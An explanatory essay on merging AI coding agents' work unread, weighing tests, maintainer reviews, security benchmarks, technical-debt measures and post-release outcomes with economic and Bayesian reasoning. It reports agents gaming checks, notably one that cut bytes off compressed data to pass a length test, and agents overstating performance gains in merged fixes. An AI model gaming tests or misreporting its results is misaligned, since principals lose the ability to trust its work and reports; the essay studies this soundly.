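# Delegating software work to AI agents without checking the output: how far a principal can judge quality from indirect signals

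## Accepting software without reading it

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs programs and delivers finished software changes on its own. The principal is the person or organisation that delegates the work and bears the result. An agent usually delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, which a maintainer of the project may accept (merge) or reject. Traditionally, this decision relies on direct inspection, in which somebody reads the code and judges its quality. Many principals now merge agents' work after reading little or none of it, and rely on indirect signals instead. An indirect signal is any evidence about the work's quality other than direct inspection, such as a passing test, a quiet month after release or the name of the company that makes the agent. Managers, patients and car owners have always had to judge expert work in roughly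 this way, and economists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, the software engineer Simon Willison (2026) described how he stopped reading all the code that AI agents write for him. He had long distinguished vibe coding, which meant asking an AI for a program without looking at the code, from agentic engineering, in which a professional uses the same tools but applies his own knowledge of security, maintenance and performance. He approved of vibe coding for personal tools, where a bug hurts only the owner, but considered it grossly irresponsible for software that other people rely on. By May 2026 the distinction had begun to blur in his own work. The agents had become reliable enough that he no longer reviewed every line, even in production systems with real users. When he asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding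 agent, for routine web code that runs a database query and returns the result, he expects it to get the job right, though he feels guilty about not checking.

Willison felt less guilty when he remembered working as an engineering manager. When another team at a large company provides a service that resizes images, a manager who needs it reads the documentation, resizes a few images and starts building on the service without reading its code. He looks at the code only if he finds bugs or the service runs slowly. Willison calls this a "semi-black box" and has started to treat agents the same way, though uneasily, because a human team has a professional reputation to protect and Claude Code does not.

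The "semi" means that the manager can open the box, which he does when he notices a problem. This works only for faults that cause noticeable problems. Suppose the image service also keeps a copy of every customer's photograph in a folder that anyone on the internet can open. The images still come out at the right size, so the manager has no reason to look.

Code review used to keep pace without anyone planning it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Code Review*). An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. On the team that builds Claude Code, an agent called Claude Tag lands 65% of the product engineering pull requests, though that figure doesn't measure how closely anyone read them (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). *Trustworthy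 AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers cannot feasibly inspect everything and should stop trying. It proposes that, instead of the raw output, they examine selected evidence for relying on the work, such as whether it meets the requirements and where the agent was unsure.

### The argument from management

Erik Schluntz, an Anthropic researcher who works on coding agents, made the general case for accepting code unread in Anthropic's 2025 talk *Vibe coding in prod* ("prod" means production). He estimated that AI could then handle jobs that take a person about an hour, and that this length was doubling every seven months. A person can review an hour's worth of code, but once an agent produces a day's or a week's worth at a time, a principal who insists on reading all of it delays the work.

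Schluntz's favourite analogy was the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. He supposed that early programmers distrusted compilers and read their output, but stopped doing so as their systems grew. The analogy is weaker than it looks. A compiler starts from a text with an exact meaning, so its output is either right or wrong, and everyone who uses the same compiler helps to test it. An agent starts from a request in ordinary English that leaves most decisions open. Compilers also still require trust. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recall Ken Thompson's point that a program may behave correctly while its user still depends on a chain of tools that he cannot inspect.

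The comparison with managers is stronger. A chief technology officer who hires a specialist in an unfamiliar field can write acceptance tests for what the finished work must do and see whether they pass. A product manager who cannot read the code can use the feature. A chief executive with no training in accounting can spot-check the facts and slices of data he does understand to gain confidence in the whole financial model. In each case the manager verifies the work at a level he understands, without knowing the details beneath it. Schluntz called the problem as old as civilisation, and thought software engineers find it strange only because they are used to understanding their own work in full detail.

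Schluntz made one exception for technical debt, the shortcuts and tangles in code that do no harm today but make later changes slower and riskier. An accountant's figures and a product's behaviour can be checked from outside, but he knew of no good way to check for technical debt without being an expert in the code. He therefore confined unread code to "leaf nodes", the parts of a system that nothing else depends on. Debt in a leaf node stays there because nobody is likely to build on it. The core of the system still needs engineers who understand it deeply, although he expected that core to shrink as models improved.

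The talk described a 22,000-line change, much of it Claude's work, that Anthropic had merged into the production code it uses for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). People spent days on the requirements and on guiding the agent. Most of the change was in leaf nodes, and humans reviewed the parts that would have to stay easy to extend. The team worried most about stability, so it ran long stress tests. It also designed the system so that a person could easily check its outputs against its inputs. Schluntz said the team ended up as confident in this change as in any other. He works for the company that sells the agent and gave no figures on how the change fared afterwards, so the case is better evidence of how a careful team delegates such work than of how often that succeeds.

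An audience member then asked about security, citing reports of vibe-coded apps that were highly vulnerable to attack. Schluntz answered that the principal has to know enough to recognise what is dangerous, and that Anthropic's change ran entirely offline. Neither point gives the principal a way to verify security from outside. Recognising danger takes expertise, which the manager in his examples lacks, and running offline only keeps attackers away. Security therefore seems to be a second exception, alongside technical debt. Schluntz more or less conceded this when he said he did not think people with no technical background should try to build a business this way.

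### How common the practice is

It is hard to say how many principals accept software without reading it, because surveys use the word "review", which can mean many things. The most useful numbers come from LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In 2026 it surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Sean Michael Kerner, 2026) reports that only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

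In the same survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code and not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. Much of what these organisations count as review evidently already relies partly on indirect signals, and for the 11% it relies on them almost entirely.

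The 26% counts only respondents who are very confident, so the other 74% include those who are only fairly confident. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from the impression that human reviewers cannot cope. It does follow its own advice. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship with no human review.

Other surveys suggest the same, and their sponsors have similar interests. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, reports in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* that 96% of the more than 1,100 developers who responded did not fully trust AI-generated code, yet only 48% always verified it before committing it. A survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining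 it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). By contrast, a separate report from LeadDev put the share of organisations that require human review of all AI-generated code at 57%. The samples differ, so these percentages are not directly comparable, and a review requirement does not guarantee that reviewers read the code carefully.

### Search, experience and credence

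A principal who accepts software without reading it will later learn only some of what reading would have shown. Economists classify goods by when the buyer can find out how good they are. Phillip Nelson introduced the basic distinction between search and experience qualities in 1970 and restated it a few years later in *Advertising as Information*. He wrote that a buyer can determine search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before the purchase. Experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, become known only afterwards. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Their typical example was a repair.

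*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) works through the example of a car repair. The owner can see that the car runs again, but he cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. He may not know whether the mechanic did all the work on the bill, which is why folk advice says to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the boot. The paper also cites a Swiss study in which an ordinary person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a doctor's relative. This gap is what one would expect if surgeons operate more freely on people who cannot judge the need, though doctors may also differ from their patients in other ways.

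*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes the 1973 paper as tracing the problem to two conditions. The customer lacks the expertise to assess what he needs, and it is cheaper for the same supplier to diagnose the fault and do the work. Both conditions hold when a principal asks a coding agent to fix a crash, because the agent decides what caused the crash and then writes the repair. It may rewrite three modules when changing one line would have been enough, which economists would call overtreatment. Or it may suppress the error message without fixing the cause, which is undertreatment.

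Undertreatment is a greater risk in software than in car repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that if the owner pays only for a car that runs, the mechanic cannot get away with doing too little, but may still do or charge too much. Checking that a program runs protects the principal much less. A login page that admits every legitimate user appears to the principal to work, even if it also admits an attacker who types the right string of characters into the password box.

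*The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) reports that difficulties with Nelson's scheme disappear once search and experience are applied to attributes instead of whole goods. Aleti and colleagues list correctness, reliability, performance, robustness and security among the parts of software's technical quality, and technical debt belongs on the list too. A principal who does not read code finds out about these attributes at very different times, so software should be classified attribute by attribute rather than as one kind of good.

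| Part of quality | How the principal finds out | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, presence of a requested feature | Opens the program before merging | Search |
| Right results on everyday inputs | Tries some cases before merging | Search, for the cases tried |
| Reliability, speed under real load, behaviour on odd inputs | Waits while people use it | Experience |
| Results that look plausible and are wrong | Compares them with another source, or never | Experience or credence |
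| Security | Suffers an attack and notices it, or never | Credence |
| Ease of later change (technical debt) | Pays more for later work, without knowing why | Credence |

Visible quality is what a user can notice by running the software, and it covers the search and experience rows of the table. Hidden quality is what use does not readily reveal, mainly security and ease of later change. The plausible wrong answer falls somewhere between the two. Hidden faults can eventually surface, since a breach may become public or a project may slow down severely, but by then the principal has long since accepted the work, and often much more from the same agent.

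The classification also depends on the principal. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem. The same goes for a principal who can program. Willison could read his agents' code and check its security with some effort, but he increasingly chooses not to. The chief executive in Schluntz's example couldn't check it without hiring someone who can read code.

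How the principal works can also move a fault from one row to another. V and colleagues imagine a single patch, a small repair to a program, handled in two ways. In one, a developer reads the patch before accepting it and catches the error if there is one. In the other, the agent commits the patch without review, and nobody notices that it is subtly wrong until it fails in production. In Nelson's terms, delegation changes the patch's correctness from a search quality to an experience quality.

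### How a signal changes a belief

A signal carries information to the extent that it turns up more often with good work than with bad. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the probability of seeing the signal when the work is good, divided by the probability of seeing it when the work is bad. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, then gives the effect on what the principal should believe. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the work is good divided by the chance that it is bad:

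odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, however impressive the signal looks. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

Suppose a principal believes, before seeing any results, that there is a 70% chance that an agent's work is sound. This starting belief is the prior. The tests pass for 98% of sound work. They also pass for 60% of unsound work, because they cover only some of what can go wrong. Out of 1,000 such jobs, 700 are sound, and 686 of these pass. Of the 300 unsound jobs, 180 pass. So 866 jobs pass, and 79% of them are sound. Multiplying the prior odds (70 to 30, or about 2.33) by the likelihood ratio (0.98 divided by 0.60, or about 1.63) gives the same answer, since the resulting odds of about 3.8 to 1 correspond to 79%.

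The same calculation can be done for security, again with a prior of 70%. Ordinary tests check features and seldom attempt a break-in, so insecure work passes nearly as often as secure work, say 95% of the time against 98%. The likelihood ratio is 1.03. Of 1,000 jobs, 686 secure ones and 285 insecure ones pass, so passing raises the probability that a job is secure from 70% to only about 71%. The same test results are modest evidence of one kind of quality and almost no evidence of another, so it makes little sense to call a signal reliable without naming the quality it is supposed to indicate.

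Failing the same tests is much more informative than passing them. Only 2% of sound work fails, compared with 40% of unsound work, so out of 1,000 jobs, 14 sound and 120 unsound ones fail. A failure therefore lowers the principal's confidence that the work is sound from 70% to about 10%. Checks that good work nearly always passes are often better at exposing bad work than at confirming good work. For a pass alone to raise the principal's confidence from 70% to 95%, the tests would have to let through no more than about 12% of unsound work, but in this example they let through 60%.

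Several weak signals can add up to a strong one if their errors are independent, a condition people easily forget. If a second set of tests has the same likelihood ratio as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first set's, passing the second set as well raises the belief from 79% to 86%. If the second set misses exactly the faults that the first missed, the belief stays at 79%. Principals who collect reassurances from one source are often closer to this second case than they think.

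How confident a principal can be after the tests pass also depends heavily on the prior. Willison has repeatedly watched agents get routine web endpoints right. If his prior is 95%, a pass on the tests raises it to about 97%, so he had nearly all of his confidence before the tests ran. Anyone who accepts unread code for an unfamiliar kind of job lacks the prior that justified his habit.

Whether to skip the reading depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that reading a change takes an hour and would catch any fault, and that an unsound change takes ten hours to fix later. At 70% confidence, skipping the reading leads to three hours of repairs on average, and at 79% to about two, so the principal should still read. At 95% the average is half an hour, and he can reasonably leave the code unread. Schluntz's leaf nodes and his offline system limit the harm bad code can do, though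 they are not evidence that the code is good. A payment system connected to the internet lacks that protection. The loss from a breach can far exceed ten hours of work, and passing ordinary tests has raised confidence in the system's security by about one percentage point.

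## Working software and passing tests

The most natural check for a principal who does not read code is to use the program. He can also run tests, which are small programs that feed the software an input and compare the result with an expected one. Both methods cover only some of the inputs the software could receive and some of the properties it should have, so the rest stays unknown.

If a program has handled *n* randomly chosen jobs without a failure, the principal can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/*n* of such jobs, because a program that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of handling them all correctly. After 300 correct invoices, for example, he can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of invoices will go wrong. The rule covers only failures he would notice, and only invoices like those he tried. A program that mishandles 29 February can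 run correctly for almost four years. The rule also doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that nobody tried.

Tests from the principal or a third party are better evidence than tests the agent writes itself, because an agent that misread the request will probably misread it again when it writes the tests. Coding benchmarks offer a way to measure how much better they are. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the agent's code passes tests that experts prepared in advance.

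*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks and found that 34.4% broke a requirement of the task. For each solution, one AI agent split the task description into separate requirements and wrote new tests for those the solution might violate. The researchers kept a new test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, and a second AI agent checked that the task description required the tested behaviour. Every solution counted as breaking a requirement therefore fails a test that anyone can rerun.

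Some of these failures were honest mistakes. One agent wrote a feature for assigning values to a list in steps, and it failed when a user assigned a list to its own reverse. The official tests only covered assignments between two separate lists. Another case looks more like cheating. A task required compressed snapshots, and the official test checked only that the compressed data was shorter than a baseline. The agent's code cut bytes off the end until the data was short enough. The result passed but was no longer a valid compressed file.

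Of 8,862 attempts, 2,942 passed both the official tests and the audit. The official tests had also passed 1,545 (26%) of the other 5,920. If the official tests rejected no sound work, a pass was 3.8 times as likely for sound work as for unsound work. With this likelihood ratio, a pass raised the probability that a solution was sound from 33% to 66%. That is a useful signal, but few principals will write tests as thorough as a benchmark's. The estimate is rough and could be off in either direction. The audit counts a single missed edge case as a violation, so many of the solutions it rejected would still be useful. It may also have overlooked faults, in which case the true ratio is lower.

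A principal who cannot write tests can still click through the finished application. Vals AI scores whole applications this way. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.52%, but no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test, so even the visible features are worth checking one by one.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of people who read the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with automated tests that check whether a proposed fix works. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models released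 between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They reviewed it on GitHub as they normally would, decided whether to accept it or request changes, and gave the main reason for each rejection. Reviewers differ in taste and strictness, so METR also had them judge 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

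After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones, compared with 35 points without it. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions. Failing the tests was much more conclusive than passing them. The 31 failing patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one problem.

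Patches were rejected for three main reasons. Some did not solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code in the project, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix changed as models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but fewer patches failed the tests and more failed only on code quality. A principal may eventually notice a bug or a broken feature when using the software, but he won't see poor code quality.

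METR does not claim the gap shows that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automated checks. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. Several generations of models have since overtaken the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

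Newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards, at least on hard tasks. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write down what would make them accept or refuse a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 150 tasks. A solution that breaks any essential criterion scores zero, and the rest earn a weighted score for quality. At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores are already dated, since Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

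One FrontierCode task shows how a change can behave correctly and still deserve rejection. The task was to add a single function through which the program would print all its warnings. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The printed text is the same either way, so a user could not discover the inconsistency by running the program. But if a developer later changes the new function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there.

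### Function and security

The gap is wider for security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each solution for both function and security. The researchers found features in open-source projects that human developers had first written with a security hole and later repaired. They removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. The project's ordinary tests showed whether the feature worked, and tests from the later repair showed whether the agent's version had the same hole.

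The resulting benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks. The agent that solved the most was Claude 4 Sonnet running in a framework called SWE-agent. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but about four in five of those solutions were insecure, so its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks.

One of these solutions checked passwords for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The safe version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned an answer immediately for those accounts. The answer was right, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed. A principal who tried to log in with correct and incorrect passwords would have found nothing wrong.

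Every SusVibes task comes from a place where a human had already made a security mistake, so the benchmark overstates how often ordinary code is insecure. It is a fair guide to how little you can infer about security from a working feature when a security mistake is easy to make.

Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, has run newer models on tasks from the same benchmark. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports its results for September. The company does not count a solution if the agent copied or remembered the project's actual fix.

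| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% | Endor Labs |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | Compagna |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | Compagna |

Fable 5.1 produced working code about as often as Opus 4.6, which Endor Labs tested in March 2026, but Fable 5.1's code was secure more than three times as often. A principal who only tried out the features would have seen hardly any difference. The two models ran in different frameworks, and Endor Labs has since refined how it detects when a model reproduces a fix it remembers, so part of the improvement may come from these differences in method. More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions were still insecure.

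An improvement in security can be as hard for a user to notice as a flaw. In one task involving Home Assistant, software for controlling household devices, the developers had once made the error log available at an address that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Fable 5.1 found in the existing code that addresses of this type skip the check, and it put the log behind the login. A logged-in owner would have seen the same log in both versions.

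### Code that becomes harder to change

Technical debt appears only as a program grows, but most benchmarks stop after one task. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, with 196 stages in total, in which an agent builds a program and then repeatedly extends it. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes what the program must do and leaves its internal design to the agent, which never sees the tests.

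In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version searches Python files for exact text and simple patterns. The second adds two more languages, the third searches by the grammatical structure of the code, the fourth can correct what it finds, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the first version will pass the first set of tests, but it then has to rewrite much of the program for the second version and again for the fifth. An agent that kept the language rules separate can add to them instead.

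No agent completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of the stages. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of the stages, and all the tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly mentioned or showed at 66.8%. That last set is close to what a principal would try for himself, so he could easily form a far better impression of the program than the full tests would support.

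Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their main measure, structural erosion, starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths that a run can take through a function. They give each function a weight and then ask how much of the total weight lies in complicated functions:

weight of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ weight of all functions

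Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten small functions, each with 9 lines and a complexity of 3. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones 90 together, so erosion is 200/290, or 69%. If a developer splits the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion falls to zero and every test gives the same result as before.

The agents' programs averaged 68% on this measure, against 34% for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. It also rose about five times as much per stage in the agents' runs as per sampled commit (a saved change to the code) in the human projects, though this comparison is loose because a stage adds a whole feature and a commit may change a few lines. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. Some of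 that increase would have happened even with tidy code, since later stages have more to preserve. The study does not separate this effect from that of erosion, and the principal paying the bill could not do so either.

Scores have probably risen since. Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026) lists an unverified community rerun in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each passed 10 of 30 stages, but the rerun covered only six problems, with one run per model.

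A merge shows that someone responsible for the project accepted the change, but the change may still introduce problems. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 merged bug fixes that five coding agents had made to Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that checks code for known kinds of problem without running it, on each project before and after the fix. New problems appeared in 190 of the fixes, or 16%. Nearly nine in ten of these problems made the code harder to maintain, such as repeated text and overly complicated functions. There were also 48 bugs, and in about half of them the code called a function with the wrong number of inputs, which can crash a program. Some agents introduced more problems than others, mostly because they made larger changes.

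Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a successful merge does not reliably reflect the quality of the code. Their data support a more limited claim, that merged fixes sometimes contain serious faults a simple tool can find. The study includes no rejected fixes, so it cannot show how much more often maintainers merge good work than bad. It also includes no human fixes for comparison. SonarQube flagged nothing new in 84% of the merged changes.

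In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make software faster. A principal could in principle check such fixes directly by timing the program. Of the 30, 18 delivered the improvement, 3 helped less than the agent had claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered, although a speed-up should not change the results. Among rejected fixes, only 6 of 23 claims held up, so the maintainers' decisions may have carried some information. But the two groups went through different procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

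In one case from the same study, Devin reported that it had cut a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Maintainers merged the change 1.1 hours after it arrived, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. For an outside principal, a merge like this is evidence that someone looked at the change, but much weaker evidence that it does what the agent said.

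### Why effort moves to what is measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) gives economists' standard explanation for work that is good where people measure it and poor elsewhere. It considers a worker who divides his effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In its best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to drill the skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not cover.

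A simple version of their model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a programmer on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week and does not mind how he divides them between adding features and making the code secure. His employer can ask for 25 hours on features and 15 on security, and get them. If the employer then adds a bonus for each feature, however small, the programmer will spend all 40 hours on features because security work earns him nothing extra. An employer who needs both does better to pay no bonus. This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If work on one also makes the other easier, a bonus can improve both.

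Part of this carries over to a trained model. Developers train coding models with reinforcement learning, and passing tests is a convenient reward because a computer can check it millions of times. Two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one has a security hole. Training therefore doesn't favour the secure program, and it favours the insecure one if that is easier to get working. This would happen even if the model never got tired or wanted money. The agent that cut bytes off a compressed file did what a reward based only on those tests would encourage, though nobody outside the company that trained it knows exactly how it was trained.

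Some evidence suggests that today's models trade off function against hidden quality. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet to identify likely security risks before writing each feature, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Orlanski and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code cut its average erosion from 49% to 21%, but also cut the share of stages at which it passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. Training seems to have favoured function, at least for a time. Gemini 3 Pro solved more than twice as many SusVibes tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three frameworks, but on tasks that all the models could solve, its code was secure 21.4% of the time, against 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

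Other parts of the theory do not fit AI agents. Holmström and Milgrom's employer can weaken the bonus and get a more balanced worker. A principal who stops running tests gets no such benefit, because the developer chose the rewards and training ended before the job began. He can still change his instructions, which is how both research teams shifted the balance. A model's capacity for work is also not fixed. It can use more computation on a job, and a more capable model can improve at everything together. Between versions 5.0 and 5.1, for example, Claude Fable's rate of working solutions rose from 60.3% to 87.2% and its rate of secure ones from 19.6% to 37.4%. Models can also have some of the qualities that earn no reward, because they first learn from human code, including its good and bad habits. And a developer can add security tests to the training, so that the reward measures part of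 the quality that was hidden.

As models are trained more intensively to produce working features, a working feature gives the principal weaker evidence about the rest of the code. A human programmer who gets difficult features right has often also learned to avoid common security mistakes, so one skill suggests the other. The results for Opus 4.6 show how large the gap between these skills can be in a model.

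### When visible behaviour is nearly enough

Still, not every program needs someone to read its code. Someone who asks an agent for a script to rename his holiday photos can run it on a copy of the folder and look at the result. The script may be ugly and full of untested cases, but there is little chance that it will harm him.

Low stakes are the simplest reason for a principal to rely on what he can see. If fixing a mistake would take less time than reading the script, reading it isn't worthwhile, however likely a mistake is.

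It also helps if the principal is the program's only user. The inputs that matter are then the ones he will give it, so his own trials are a good sample of them, and no customer suffers if he is wrong. This holds only while strangers can't give the program input. A personal assistant that reads incoming email, for example, takes input from anyone who writes to its user.

When a change is easy to undo, a fault in it can do damage for less time. If a new page layout confuses people, the site's owner can restore the old one in a minute. But the owner has to notice the problem first, and some effects can't be undone, such as a payment going to the wrong account or someone downloading a customer list.

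Technical debt matters least in Schluntz's leaf nodes, which nothing else depends on. The decline that Orlanski and colleagues measured came from extending the same code repeatedly. A one-off chart or a page for a single event may never need a second version, and if it does, the agent can write a new one from scratch. But limiting agents to leaf nodes protects the principal only against debt. A file upload form, for example, may be a leaf node and still let an attacker into the server.

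These conditions can stop holding even if the code stays the same. An analyst might use an unread script for a year to tidy her own spreadsheets without trouble. If the finance department then adopts it for the monthly accounts, the script will have to process spreadsheets she never tried, and other people's work will depend on the results.

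## What happens after release: incidents, reverts and rework

After release, a program's users try far more inputs than the principal could, and some of them complain when it breaks. Even a principal who can't read code can count outages and bug reports, see whether developers reverted (undid) a change, and use standard tools to measure how many of the delivered lines someone has since rewritten. He also knows which projects got finished. These outcomes are closer to what he cares about than any test result is, but each can have causes other than the quality of the work.

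| Outcome | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | A serious fault reached users | Hardware, heavy traffic or older code may have caused it |
| Bug report | A user noticed something wrong | A popular program attracts more reports |
| Revert | Someone thought the change bad enough to undo | Developers mostly revert while undoing is still easy |
| Rewritten lines | The code did not last | Developers also rewrite good code to extend it |
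| Finished project | The work reached the people who wanted it | Many people contributed, and hidden faults may remain |

Three obstacles make incidents, reverts and rework harder to use as signals of quality. A fault may take months to do harm, the principal may not know which change or person caused the harm, and some faults have no visible effect until somebody triggers them.

### Delay

Suppose that sound changes never cause a failure the principal notices, and that every unsound change eventually does, after six months on average. Suppose also that an unsound change has the same chance of failing each day until it fails. The chance that the principal notices no failure from an unsound change in its first *t* months is then e^(−*t*/6), which is 85% for one month, 61% for three months and 14% for a year.

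A principal who starts out 70% confident in a change should be 73% confident after a month with no reported problems, 79% after three months and about 95% after a year. Three months raise his confidence about as much as the test results did in the first section's example. But if he merges 20 changes a week, he will have accepted about a thousand more by the end of the year, and the agent's developer will probably have replaced the model that wrote the first one.

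Early results can also miss a difference that appears later. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) summarise their earlier study of code that agents and people had added to the same open-source projects. In the first two weeks after a merge, developers changed the two kinds of code at practically the same rate. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge, they had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's.

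### Attribution

Suppose an online shop's checkout page fails on a Friday. On Monday, an agent's change made each purchase hold its database connection slightly longer. On Wednesday, an engineer lowered the number of connections to save money, and on Friday a sale doubled the traffic. If any one of these had not happened, the page would have kept working. The principal might blame the agent, the engineer or nobody, and his record of the agent's performance will depend on which he chooses.

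Company-wide totals have the same problem. Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' activity, worked with OpenAI to study coding tools. At the companies that used AI most, 9.5% of pull requests were linked to a bug report, compared with a baseline of 7.5%. Jellyfish acknowledged that AI might be causing more bugs, helping teams fix more of them, or both. It found it somewhat reassuring that there was no comparable rise in reverts.

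Another Jellyfish article suggests that many companies cautiously give AI low-risk work, such as backlogs of old bugs. That policy alone would raise the share of pull requests linked to bug reports, even if the AI never introduced a bug. It would also make agents look safer than they are, since a mistake in low-risk work is less likely to cause an outage. A principal who compares his agent's incidents with his engineers' has to ask whether both did equally risky work.

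### How long the code lasts

There is more data on rewritten lines than on incidents or reverts, because software projects keep a history of every change. Researchers call the time until someone changes or deletes a line its survival. If agents wrote disposable code, developers would presumably replace it sooner than code written by people.

Published studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines last longer than those of every agent studied. Kraishan found that developers reworked code from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor less than human code, and code from Codex and Devin about as much as human code. To test how much such results depend on method, Rahman and colleagues compared agents' code with people's in 88 defensible ways. They used 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull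 requests had added to 215 repositories (stores of a project's code and its history).

The analyses differed in choices that sound minor, such as whether renaming a variable counts as changing a line and whether a huge pull request should count for more than a small one. Even following a line through a project's history is difficult. Inserting a line at the top of a file shifts every line below it, so a method that looks for each line at its old position will report changes that never happened. When Rahman and colleagues checked such a method by hand, only 36% of the changes it reported were real.

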